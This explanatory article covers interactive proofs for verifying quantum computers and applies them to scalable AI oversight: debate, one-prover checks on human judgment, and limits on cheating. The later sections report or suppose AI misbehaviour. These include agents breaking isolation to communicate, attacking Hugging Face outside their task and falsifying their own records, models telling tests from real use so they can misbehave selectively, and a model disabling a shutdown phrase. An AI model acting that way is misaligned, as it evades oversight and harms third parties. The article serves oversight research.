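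To check a gate, the verifier samples a string from the state after the gate and compares its amplitude with the value calculated from the previous state. If the next gate is a Hadamard on the second qubit and the verifier samples 11, the amplitude should be (−0.6 − 0)/√2 = −0.424. Checking a gate on one or two qubits requires at most four amplitudes from the previous state. An oracle gate only changes signs, so checking it requires one earlier amplitude and one oracle query. The verifier also checks that the computation starts in the right state and that the last state gives the claimed answer with high probability.

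If the claim is false, at least one pair of neighbouring states must be noticeably inconsistent. The inconsistency may be as small as the inverse square of the number of gates, and the chance that one sample exposes it shrinks as the square of the inconsistency. The number of samples for each gate therefore grows as the fourth power of the number of gates. This growth is polynomial, but for 100 gates the bounds in the proof require about five trillion samples per gate, which is far from practical.

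A single prover could invent a different table entry each time, depending on what the verifier had already asked. Two provers prevent this:

1. The verifier sends its random coin tosses to one prover, which returns every table entry that the verifier would read.
2. The verifier runs the spot checks on those entries and rejects if any of them fails.
3. It picks one of the entries at random and asks the other prover for it.
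4. It accepts if the two answers agree.

The prover in step 3 sees only one location, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If that table is false, the other prover must either report entries that fail the checks or report one that differs from the table. The verifier catches a difference with probability at least one over the number of entries, and repetition makes the error small.

The honest provers are still too powerful. According to Bouland and colleagues, they appear to need at least the power of a quantum computer that can keep only the runs with a chosen outcome, however rare. A likely reason is that each conditional probability concerns only the runs that begin with a particular string, and a real machine might almost never see that string again.

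The protocol also shows that quantum computation is easier to check in this setting than some classical problems. A prover who lies about a table of zeros would fool a verifier with two provers as easily as a verifier with one, because the verifier still cannot find the changed bit.

### An oracle with no single-prover proof

In September 2026, Bouland and colleagues showed that a second prover makes an essential difference here. They constructed an oracle relative to which a version of forrelation, a problem in BQP, has no interactive proof with one prover, even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power.

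Let f and g assign +1 or −1 to each of the N = 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Their forrelation is

forr(f, g) = N^(−3/2) · Σ f(x) · (−1)^(x·y) · g(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of strings x and y. It lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well g matches the Fourier transform of f. For example, with n = 2, let f be −1 on the string 11 and +1 on the other three. This function equals its own Fourier transform, so forr(f, f) = 1. If g is +1 everywhere, forr(f, g) = 1/2.

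A quantum circuit with one query outputs 1 with probability (1 + forr(f, g))/2. Bouland and colleagues consider the problem of distinguishing two kinds of input. In the random kind, every sign of f and g is an independent coin toss, and the forrelation is almost always at most 1/16. In the correlated kind, f is the signs of N random numbers drawn from a bell curve, g is the signs of their Fourier transform, and the forrelation is almost always at least 1/4. The circuit therefore outputs 1 at least 62.5% of the time on correlated inputs and at most 53.1% of the time on random ones, so a fixed number of repetitions is enough to tell them apart.

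To show that no interactive proof can do this, one has to consider the best possible prover. Bouland and colleagues use an older result to assume that the verifier sends only random coin tosses and consults the oracle at the end. One can then calculate the best prover's chance of success from a tree of possible messages, averaging over the coin tosses at each verifier turn and taking the maximum over the replies at each prover turn. Suppose the verifier tosses one coin and the prover has two possible replies. If one reply succeeds after heads and neither succeeds after tails, the maxima are 1 and 0, and the average is 1/2.

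The rest of the argument shows that such a tree of averages and maxima gives nearly the same result on both kinds of input.

1. Each possible series of readings at the end of the conversation gets a score, which is the verifier's decision (1 or 0) minus the number of readings that disagree with the oracle. The true series scores the actual decision and every other series scores at most 0, so the maximum of the scores is the decision.
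2. These scores also make sense if the oracle's signs are replaced by arbitrary real numbers. The whole tree then becomes a convex function of 2N numbers, because averages and maxima preserve convexity.
3. A smooth approximation replaces each maximum. For a polynomial-time verifier, this keeps the function convex and limits how steeply it can slope and bend.
4. In terms of the bell-curve numbers behind the signs, correlated inputs differ from random ones only in small correlations, each of size 1/√N, between the numbers for f and those for g. Because the function bends so little, introducing these correlations barely changes its average.

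The smoothness bounds do not cover taking signs, because the sign function jumps at zero. Convexity limits the error from smoothing out that jump. Without convexity, the bounds would be useless, since every yes/no function of the signs has a smooth extension with small derivatives.

The best prover's average chance of success differs between the two kinds of input by at most a polynomial in n divided by 2^(n/8), so a verifier cannot reliably accept one kind and reject the other. A standard construction then puts inputs of many lengths into one oracle, so that every verifier fails on at least one of them. The forrelation result of Raz and Tal already ruled out proofs with fewer than about n/log n messages, and the new result rules out proofs with any polynomial number.

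The argument fails for two provers because we cannot take the maximum separately at each point of the conversation. Each prover sees only its own messages, so it must give the same reply in any two conversations that look the same to it. We therefore have to maximize over complete strategies, each of which can be an exponentially long table, and the limits on steepness and bending become too weak to use. Together with the two-prover protocol, the one-prover result gives the first oracle relative to which two provers can prove more than one prover can, answering a question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis.

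Bouland and colleagues derive another separation, directly about efficient provers. Relative to some oracle, there is a problem that a quantum computer can decide but no efficient quantum prover can prove to a classical verifier. The problem's yes answers have short classical witnesses, so an all-powerful prover could convince the verifier by sending one.

### A harder problem with an easier proof

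A quantum problem can be hard for classical computers and still be provable. In October 2026, Mantri constructed an oracle problem that lies outside the polynomial hierarchy but has a proof with an efficient quantum prover. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by allowing any fixed number of alternating conditions, such as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move that wins". All earlier problems with such proofs were either in AM, near the bottom of the hierarchy, or known only to lie outside MA relative to an oracle.

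The problem is a variant of recursive Fourier sampling on a tree. Each node has a secret s and two tables. The code table lists the parity s·x for each string x, and the data table holds arbitrary bits. The node's value is the data table's entry at position s. If s = 10, for example, the code table's entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the node's value is the data table's entry at 10. Every entry in both tables is the value of a child node, and the oracle stores only the bits at the bottom of the tree.

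To prove a node's value, the prover states its secret. The verifier picks three random entries of the code table and works out what they should be. It now has four claims about smaller nodes, three from the code table and one from the data table. It checks those in the same way until it reaches the bottom, where it reads the bits itself.

The soundness proof shows that F false claims at the same level all survive with probability at most 4⁻ᶠ. If the prover gives the right secret for a false claim, the claim about the data table must be false, so at least one false claim remains. If the secret is wrong, each of the three code claims is false with probability 1/2. A false claim survives with probability at most 1/4, and a true one may always survive, so all three survive with probability at most (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4)³, or 24.4%. With only two code claims, the bound would be 39.1%, which is above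 the 1/4 that the proof requires.

The verifier checks all the nodes at one level together, so a tree of height h takes 2h messages and 4ʰ readings. The height is at most one eighth of log₂ n, so a tree can have two levels when n = 65,536. The verifier then exchanges four messages and reads at most 16 bits from a table of more than 2^69,000.

Mantri also shows that the number of messages can grow arbitrarily slowly, but that no proof for the problem can use a constant number of messages. The protocol works because the verifier can test each secret at random places, but nobody knows a comparable way to test a forrelation.

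### Quantum algorithms that never err

The forrelation algorithm sometimes gives the wrong answer, but a problem can be hard to verify even when a quantum computer solves it without error. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, 2026) constructs an oracle problem that a quantum computer solves with certainty using three queries, but that has no interactive proof with one prover and lies outside the polynomial hierarchy. EQP is the class of problems that quantum computers solve in polynomial time without error.

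Their problem promises that the forrelation is exactly +1/2 or exactly −1/2. The one-query circuit outputs 1 with probability p = 3/4 in one case and 1/4 in the other. Amplitude amplification uses two more queries to change p to p(3 − 4p)², which is 0 for p = 3/4 and 1 for p = 1/4.

The hard part was finding inputs that had exactly these forrelations but that a verifier still could not distinguish. Oral and Podder start with random-looking inputs whose forrelation is close to the target. They group the entries of g that contribute equally to the sum and adjust the number of +1s in some groups until the total is exact. The positions of the +1s within each group stay random, which makes the adjustment hard to detect.

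### What the oracle results imply

Any protocol that answers the open question positively must use a technique that fails relative to some oracle, so its proof cannot treat the quantum computation as a black box. Aaronson and colleagues had suggested first looking for a single-prover protocol in the oracle setting, as a step towards one with an efficient prover, but that approach is now ruled out.

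Bouland and colleagues note that Mahadev's protocol has two ingredients of the required kind. One is the hardness of LWE, which disappears relative to an oracle that solves LWE. The other is the conversion of a circuit into local checks that use only X and Z, which assumes that each gate acts on a few qubits, whereas an oracle gate can act on every qubit at once. The conversion needs no cryptography, so the oracle results do not rule out a protocol that keeps the history state but replaces LWE with some other, still unknown, way to constrain a prover of unlimited power.

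The results also do not show that the answer is negative in the real world. Relative to the oracle, they rule out protocols with even an all-powerful honest prover, but without an oracle such a prover suffices because IP = PSPACE. An efficient protocol might likewise use the circuit's description, which an oracle hides. Bouland and colleagues describe their theorem only as a possible partial explanation for the stalled progress.

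### How the researchers used AI models

All four papers disclose help from AI models. Bouland and colleagues write that ChatGPT 6 Astra generated the proof idea behind an initial version of their main theorem. That version bounded the difference in only one direction and used a more complicated pair of distributions. After more discussion with the model and among themselves, they found the two-sided bound for the original forrelation distribution, then checked and simplified the argument.

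Mantri proposed the changes to recursive Fourier sampling that led to his problem. He reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra contributed substantially to the proof that it lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, and that Claude Opus helped with drafting. Oral and Podder thought of starting from a hard distribution and repairing it. They credit ChatGPT 6.1 Sol with generating the construction and its proof, which they then verified and developed. Aaronson and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT only to prepare figures and understand earlier work.

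## Interactive proofs as a model for overseeing AI

An oracle can also represent human judgment, since one can ask a person a question and get an answer, but nobody can write out the rule that produced it. Researchers in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too long or too hard for people to check directly, use this idea to apply the theory of interactive proofs.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI model that drafts legal contracts. Only people can judge whether a passage means what it should, and errors as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions. But it would be far too expensive for experts to read a whole contract every time the model needs feedback in training.

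### People as verifiers and models as provers

| Interactive proof | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Verifier | A person, or a fixed set of rules that can put a few questions to people |
| Prover | A more capable AI model |
| Computation | Instructions in ordinary language, such as "check every clause of this contract" |
| Oracle | Human judgment, and other outside sources such as search results |

The models consult the oracle by predicting what people would say, and may lie about the result, while the verifier asks real people. The aim is to check a computation with far fewer human judgments than carrying it out would take.

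### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They also proved that, if both models play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Any such problem is equivalent to asking whether the first player can force a win in a certain two-player game. Each debater plays one side, and the judge only has to check the final position. The proof still works if that check involves an oracle.

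However, the honest debater may have to search exponentially many lines of play to find its best move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly efficient debates, in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The simplest version has three steps:

1. One model writes out every step of the computation, including the human judgments it predicts.
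2. The other model points to a step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier reads only that step and the entries it depends on, and asks a person if the step calls for judgment.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the computation. A dishonest opponent has no wrong step to point to if every step is right. A person then has to make only one of the 10,000 judgments that a contract calls for.

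People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random. Suppose a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning claims that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the other model objects, the verifier asks enough people to test that figure.

This works only if small errors in the figures cannot add up to a different conclusion. The protocol assumes that, if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K × δ, for some constant K. An average of many answers meets this condition with a small K, but their parity does not, because changing a single answer reverses it.

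The number of human judgments grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments on a single question, because the verifier has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability. (The team also checked a version with different constants in the proof assistant Lean.)

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

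These guarantees hold only if people could, in principle, check the whole written computation. For harder tasks, a dishonest model can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponential time to find. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem.

For example, an argument might have a million plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest model may detect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to locate the false step. If it picks a step at random, the judge will almost certainly find no error in it, and the dishonest model wins.

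*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites prover-estimator debate as a later way of addressing this problem. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to identify the false one. The honest model can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. This requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion, so the argument cannot depend entirely on one weak step.

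### Why the proofs should relativize

According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, holds as a rule of thumb that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

The standard one-prover proof for PSPACE fails this test because the verifier has to evaluate polynomials at numbers such as 17. In these polynomials, xy stands for "x and y". A lawyer can judge a contract with a certain clause (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but x = 17 doesn't correspond to any contract.

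The table compares what provers can establish with and without this restriction. Its second row lists NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

| Problems the verifier can decide | Provers needed if the proof need not relativize | Provers needed if it must relativize |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two that compete |
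| NEXP | Two that cannot communicate | Two that compete and can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two that cannot communicate but share entanglement | Two that compete and can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

Cross-examination means questioning fresh copies of a model that have no access to its earlier answers. Requiring the copies to agree commits the model to one enormous witness, even though the verifier reads only a small part of it. The last row includes MIP* = RE, whose proof also relies on polynomials. Its relativizing counterpart is just as unrealistic, since no computer can hold a table of unlimited size.

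Relying on competing provers requires a stronger assumption than relying on separated ones. Even if two separated provers agree in advance on how to deceive the verifier, the protocol will still catch them. But a debate between competing models is sound only if one of them does its best to expose the other.

The rule has other limits. An oracle that everyone shares represents the limits of human understanding, but not those of the models. The rule also doesn't apply to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, because ordinary interactive proofs work for them. For example, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train models to prove that their answers to such problems are correct.

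### What debate adds in the quantum case

Relative to the oracle of Bouland and colleagues, no single prover can convince a classical verifier about forrelation, even with unlimited computing power. This result and those on debate together imply that two competing provers with unlimited power can. Forrelation is in BQP, which lies in PSPACE relative to every oracle because the classical machine that adds up the amplitudes can query the oracle as it goes. Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, also relative to every oracle. The same reasoning covers the exact version of the problem studied by Oral and Podder.

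Forrelation is a rescaled sum of f(x) · (−1)^(x·y) · g(y) over all pairs of strings x and y. In a debate about its value, one prover states the total, divides the pairs into two halves and states a total for each half. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, or the two will not add up to it. The opponent picks a half with a false total, and they repeat the process on that half until one pair is left, which the verifier checks with one query to f and one to g.

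Take the earlier example with n = 2, where f is −1 on the string 11 and +1 elsewhere, g is +1 everywhere, and the forrelation is 1/2. The true sum is 4, and a prover who wants to claim a forrelation of 1 has to state a sum of 8:

| Pairs still in dispute | Prover's total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 8 | 4 |
| x begins with 1 | 4 | 0 |
| x = 11 | 4 | 0 |
| x = 11, y begins with 0 | 2 | 0 |
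| x = 11, y = 00 | 1 | −1 |

The verifier reads f(11) = −1 and g(00) = +1 and rejects the claim. With n = 50, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the debate takes only 100 rounds and two queries.

This does not give a practical way to check a quantum computer, because the honest provers need exact totals, as in the one-prover proof for PSPACE. Doubly efficient debate does not solve this problem either, because its honest debaters write out a classical computation step by step, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for quantum computations in general.

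### Checking human judgments with one prover

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful, and that nobody can be sure of meeting either condition. They look for a protocol with one prover that still works when the computation depends on human judgment.

No such protocol can work for every computation. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that some computations with a random oracle have no one-prover protocol in which the verifier does much less work than the computation. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and the prover's computing power is limited, because the result may depend on every answer. If the task is to compute the parity of 10,000 yes/no judgments, a prover can reverse the result by lying about one. A verifier who checks 200 at random has a 2% chance of catching the lie.

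Chen and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the final result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one recomputes the later questions after each change, and only the changed answers count towards the limit.

The simplest of their protocols uses cryptography:

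1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short hash of the list, which prevents it from altering the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the instructions, applied to the answers in the list, lead to these questions and the claimed result. This step needs no human judgment.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts those questions to a person and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

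Suppose that checking a contract takes 10,000 human judgments and that the verdict is 1% robust, meaning that up to 100 wrong judgments cannot change it. The verifier asks a person 2/0.01 = 200 questions. A prover with a false claim has to falsify more than 100 answers, and the chance that 200 random checks miss them all is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. With 459 questions, the chance falls below 1%. A contract that takes a million judgments would need no more questions if its verdict were equally robust.

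Another version is a proof rather than an argument. If no question depends on an earlier answer, limiting the error to 2^(−σ) takes on the order of σ/ε human judgments. In the contract example, an error below 1% takes roughly 700 judgments, ignoring constant factors. The verifier also has more other work to do in this version, and that work grows with the number and depth of the steps in the computation.

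Contracts may not be robust enough for either version. If one misplaced comma can cost millions, the verdict may depend on a single judgment. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but they leave a formal treatment open.

A separate vote on each clause would not be enough if every clause matters. With 101 votes on each of 10,000 clauses, a prover could change the verdict on one clause by falsifying 51 votes out of 1,010,000, or about 0.005%. The verifier would need about 40,000 checks, four times the number of judgments in the original task. Adding more votes per clause would not help, because the number of votes the prover has to falsify would grow only in proportion to the total.

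The protocol also treats human judgment as a fixed function. If an honest model predicted people's answers correctly 99% of the time, it would pass 200 checks in a row only 13.4% of the time. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches, as Drmota and colleagues' trapped-ion protocol allows some failed tests.

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues needs only one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any number. This might work when the oracle is a database, which can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but not when it is a person.

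Chiesa and colleagues replace robustness with signatures. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, and the prover gives a short proof that it used only signed answers. This works for every computation if one trusts the signer, and it can keep the underlying data private. Signatures save work for whoever relies on the verdict, but the people making the judgments still have to answer and sign every question that comes up in the computation, which means all 10,000 for the contract.

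### Experiments with weak judges

Experimenters have mostly tested simpler debates, in which a judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments in 2023 and 2024, human and AI judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

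Newer results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls for what judges believed beforehand to isolate the effect of debate. Human judges became more accurate, but weaker AI models showed no comparable gain in most settings. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Neither change is strong evidence on its own, because the drop misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the gain only just meets it in a study that made several comparisons.

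Competition may also be harder for the weakest judges to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This comparison covers only one pair of models. The theorems about debate do not apply to such cooperation, because they rely on each model trying to expose the other's errors.

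*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw became stronger. For a given gap in skill between overseer and system, they succeeded most often in debate.

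## Which conditions of quantum verification hold for AI

Two published papers on the relevance of quantum computing to AI safety reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (*Philosophies*, 2021) treats quantum verification as a precedent. It starts from Aharonov and Vazirani's argument that a classical verifier can test a quantum system whose behaviour it cannot predict. It then proposes that people test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same way, and that each generation of AGI test a stronger successor.

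In one of the article's schemes, each axiom and rule governing the AGI's behaviour has its own prime number. If two axioms are numbered 2 and 3, and the rule that combines them is numbered 5, the behaviour they permit is numbered 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. A behaviour numbered 77 counts as forbidden because 77 shares no factor with the system's primes. The verifier picks behaviours at random, and the prover has to show how each permitted one follows from the axioms.

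According to the article, nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely. Even with precise axioms, the arithmetic would show only that a description of a behaviour follows from them, not that the AI system behaves as described. In the quantum protocols, by contrast, the prover's answers come from the device that does the computation.

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, doubt that quantum computing will help much with AI alignment. Quantum computing has so far sped up solutions to problems that already had a formal statement, and the main problems in alignment don't have one. Sevilla and Moreno list a few possible exceptions. In one, the overseer has a quantum computer and the AI system doesn't, which is the reverse of quantum verification. Their doubts are about quantum computers as tools, and they don't assess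 verification protocols as a model for oversight.

Whether the protocols carry over to AI depends on which of the conditions they rely on also hold there. Any comparison below without a named source is an inference, not a published claim.

### An exact statement to check

In quantum verification, the claim is always exact, for example that a particular circuit outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3. Both parties can write down the circuit, and the verifier derives its checks from it.

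In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help a weak verifier force a powerful AI to tell the truth. He objects that these theorems require a mathematical statement of the claim, and nobody knows how to write one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suggests that writing that statement might be 90% of the problem, though he still hopes the approach will prove useful.

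Mathematics is the clearest case where AI systems make exact claims. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland was most worried about the results without one.

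The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Together, these 17 are 2.4% of the 722 released, but the true share with errors could be higher because experts had little time to read the manuscripts.

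Even with a Lean proof, people have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Quantum verification has the same limit, since it checks the result only against the circuit the verifier wrote down, which may be the wrong one.

Lean proofs are more like factoring than like Mahadev's protocol, because anyone can check a finished proof without interaction, secrets or limits on the prover. Interactive protocols are more useful for exact claims with no such short proof, such as that a certain model produced a certain output. Chen and colleagues note that short cryptographic proofs about exact computations are already in wide use. Such a proof could show that a company ran the AI model it advertised, but not that the output was good.

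Protocols that treat human judgment as an oracle don't need a formal definition of good behaviour. But they check only whether people would approve of certain steps, and people might approve of every step in a plan and still not want its result.

### An honest strategy that training can find

A protocol is useful only if an honest prover can do its part. For quantum computers, the IP = PSPACE protocol fails this condition. Mahadev's protocol meets it, because an engineer can write out the honest prover's circuit and run it on a large enough quantum computer.

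Developers cannot install an honest strategy in a language model in the same way. They reward behaviour that passes their checks, and training produces some behaviour that does. If the reward were acceptance in a protocol like Broadbent's, an honest prover with a true claim would earn at least 8/9 on average, and a prover with a false claim would earn at most 7/9. But training could still converge on a dishonest strategy that earns 7/9, especially if a half-learned honest strategy earns less.

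A protocol can remain sound despite bad training. Chen and colleagues note that for the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, soundness holds as usual, while completeness holds only on average over a range of inputs. If training goes badly, the verifier rejects some correct answers, but it still rarely accepts wrong ones. Debate is more fragile because its soundness also depends on how well trained the opposing model is.

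### A limit on cheating

Soundness always depends on something the prover cannot do. In the quantum protocols, the prover cannot predict the verifier's measurement, signal to a second prover, or solve the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

**Separation.** Developers can easily run several copies of a model and question them separately. The *Philosophies* article cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion to prevent several AGIs from communicating and then compare their answers, and proposes multi-prover proofs as a rigorous version. The copies can be identical, because these proofs allow the provers to agree on a plan in advance. But comparing answers is not enough, because two copies that both falsely claim to be safe will agree. Two-prover protocols work because they ask related questions that provers following a false plan cannot answer consistently. Designing such questions also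 requires a precise claim.

Keeping AI models apart has also proved difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The two-prover protocol of Reichardt and colleagues requires strict isolation, because the provers can cheat if one secretly sends the other a single bit.

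The agents communicated through a shared software repository that was not designed to keep its users apart, so the incident does not show that isolation is impossible. But an overseer has to isolate AI models with secure software, because placing them far enough apart is impractical. If two models each took a minute to answer, they would have to be 18 million kilometres apart to rule out a signal between them in that time.

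**Hardness.** An AI model on ordinary hardware probably cannot solve LWE either, unless it discovers a new attack. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has produced new results in lattice cryptography (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026), and Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude to look for cryptographic weaknesses (Willison, 2026). Neither source describes an attack on LWE.

Finding something useful for the secret to constrain is a harder problem. No known protocol ties a cryptographic secret to an AI model's judgment the way a claw-free function ties one to a qubit. The hash in Chen and colleagues' protocol commits the model to its list of answers, but a model can commit to false answers as easily as to true ones.

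Aaronson discusses another use for a secret, hiding a shutdown phrase in a model so well that even the model cannot find it. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is possible for some kinds of model, under assumptions that include a variant of LWE, but other researchers have since pointed out technical problems. Aaronson's more basic concern is that a model might disable the phrase without finding it. It could add code that blocks any response resembling a shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the phrase. A quantum prover that ignores the claw-free function fails the verifier's tests, but an AI system could lose the phrase without becoming less capable.

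### Tests that look like ordinary use

Trap tests work because the prover cannot distinguish them from the real computation. This can be proved without computational assumptions in Broadbent's protocol, while in Mahadev's it follows from the assumed hardness of LWE.

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and ordinary use. The benchmark scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary transcript, so guessing gives 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

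A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's ratings for tests and for ordinary tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. The model misbehaves only when its rating is below a cut-off, which it sets so that it misbehaves in 1% of tests.

| AUROC | Misbehaves in tests | Misbehaves in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.83 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

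With 100 independent tests, such a model would have a 37% chance of never misbehaving in any of them.

These scores measure an ability, and a model that has it may not use it to misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that measured the compliance gap, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. Another study, by Knecht and colleagues, found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test.

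Other evidence is less reassuring. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites a study in which models sometimes took more covert actions after researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally represent tests differently from ordinary prompts, even if they never mention the difference. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

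Most current models may therefore behave much the same in tests as elsewhere, but soundness has to hold even for the worst prover.

Post hoc verification, which hides only the choice of check, suggests a partial solution. An overseer could give a model real work and later pick some of the finished tasks at random to check. The model would then have no separate tests to recognise. But it could still cheat on tasks it can identify as too hard for anyone to check, and some damage could happen before a check.

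### A guarantee about answers only

Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, but it does not limit what else the prover does. A company could run a customer's circuit correctly and use another part of the same machine to decrypt the customer's email. Even rigidity, which constrains what happens inside a device, applies only to the parts the test uses.

Sevilla and Moreno considered whether quantum mechanics could reveal unwanted side effects, since a quantum computer that acts on the outside world must partly collapse its superposition. They concluded that this collapse can't be detected efficiently, because some qubits may have definite values even without it, and measuring them to check for a collapse can cause one.

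About 700 of the agents in OpenAI's evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. Someone who checked only the agents' final answers would not have learned of this serious side effect.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A quantum verifier keeps its own record of the messages, and the prover cannot edit that record. An AI overseer needs a similarly protected record of the agent's actions as well as its answers.

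Motives are even harder to check. Aaronson expects that any model from a reputable company will have claimed in testing to be helpful and harmless. Developers need to know whether it will keep acting that way after release, but theorists can prove very little about how a model responds to inputs unlike those in its training. AI developers who test a model only before release therefore have to predict its later behavior, whereas quantum verifiers avoid this problem by checking every answer they intend to use.

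### Room for honest mistakes

Drmota and colleagues' protocol can tolerate some errors by an honest device, because a few wrong rounds do not change the majority answer. A single mistake can matter much more in AI work, where one security flaw can make a whole program unsafe. If overseers tolerate errors in 2% of tasks because honest models make that many, a dishonest model that makes few accidental errors could deliberately sabotage nearly 2% of its tasks.

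Overseers would also need to know how often an honest model fails. Suppose the rate is 2%, and sabotage raises it to 2.5%. An overseer would have to check about 19,000 tasks to tell these rates apart with 99% confidence. Quantum engineers can estimate how often an honest device fails by measuring the errors in each component. AI developers have no model that they know to be honest and that is as capable as the one they are checking, so they cannot be sure that their 2% baseline is free of sabotage.

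### Reasons for optimism

Quantum verification refutes one general argument against overseeing stronger systems. The *Philosophies* article discusses Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people cannot predict the decisions of a system more intelligent than themselves, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The article argues in response that interactive proofs can limit the probability of certain kinds of behaviour even though they assume a weaker verifier. The quantum protocols support this response for exact claims, because their verifiers cannot simulate the computation and do not need to understand how the prover found its answer.

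A quantum verifier that can measure single qubits needs neither cryptography nor a second prover. In AI oversight, a similar role for a small trusted capability might be filled by reliable human judgment about one step of a task, or by a proof checker such as Lean.

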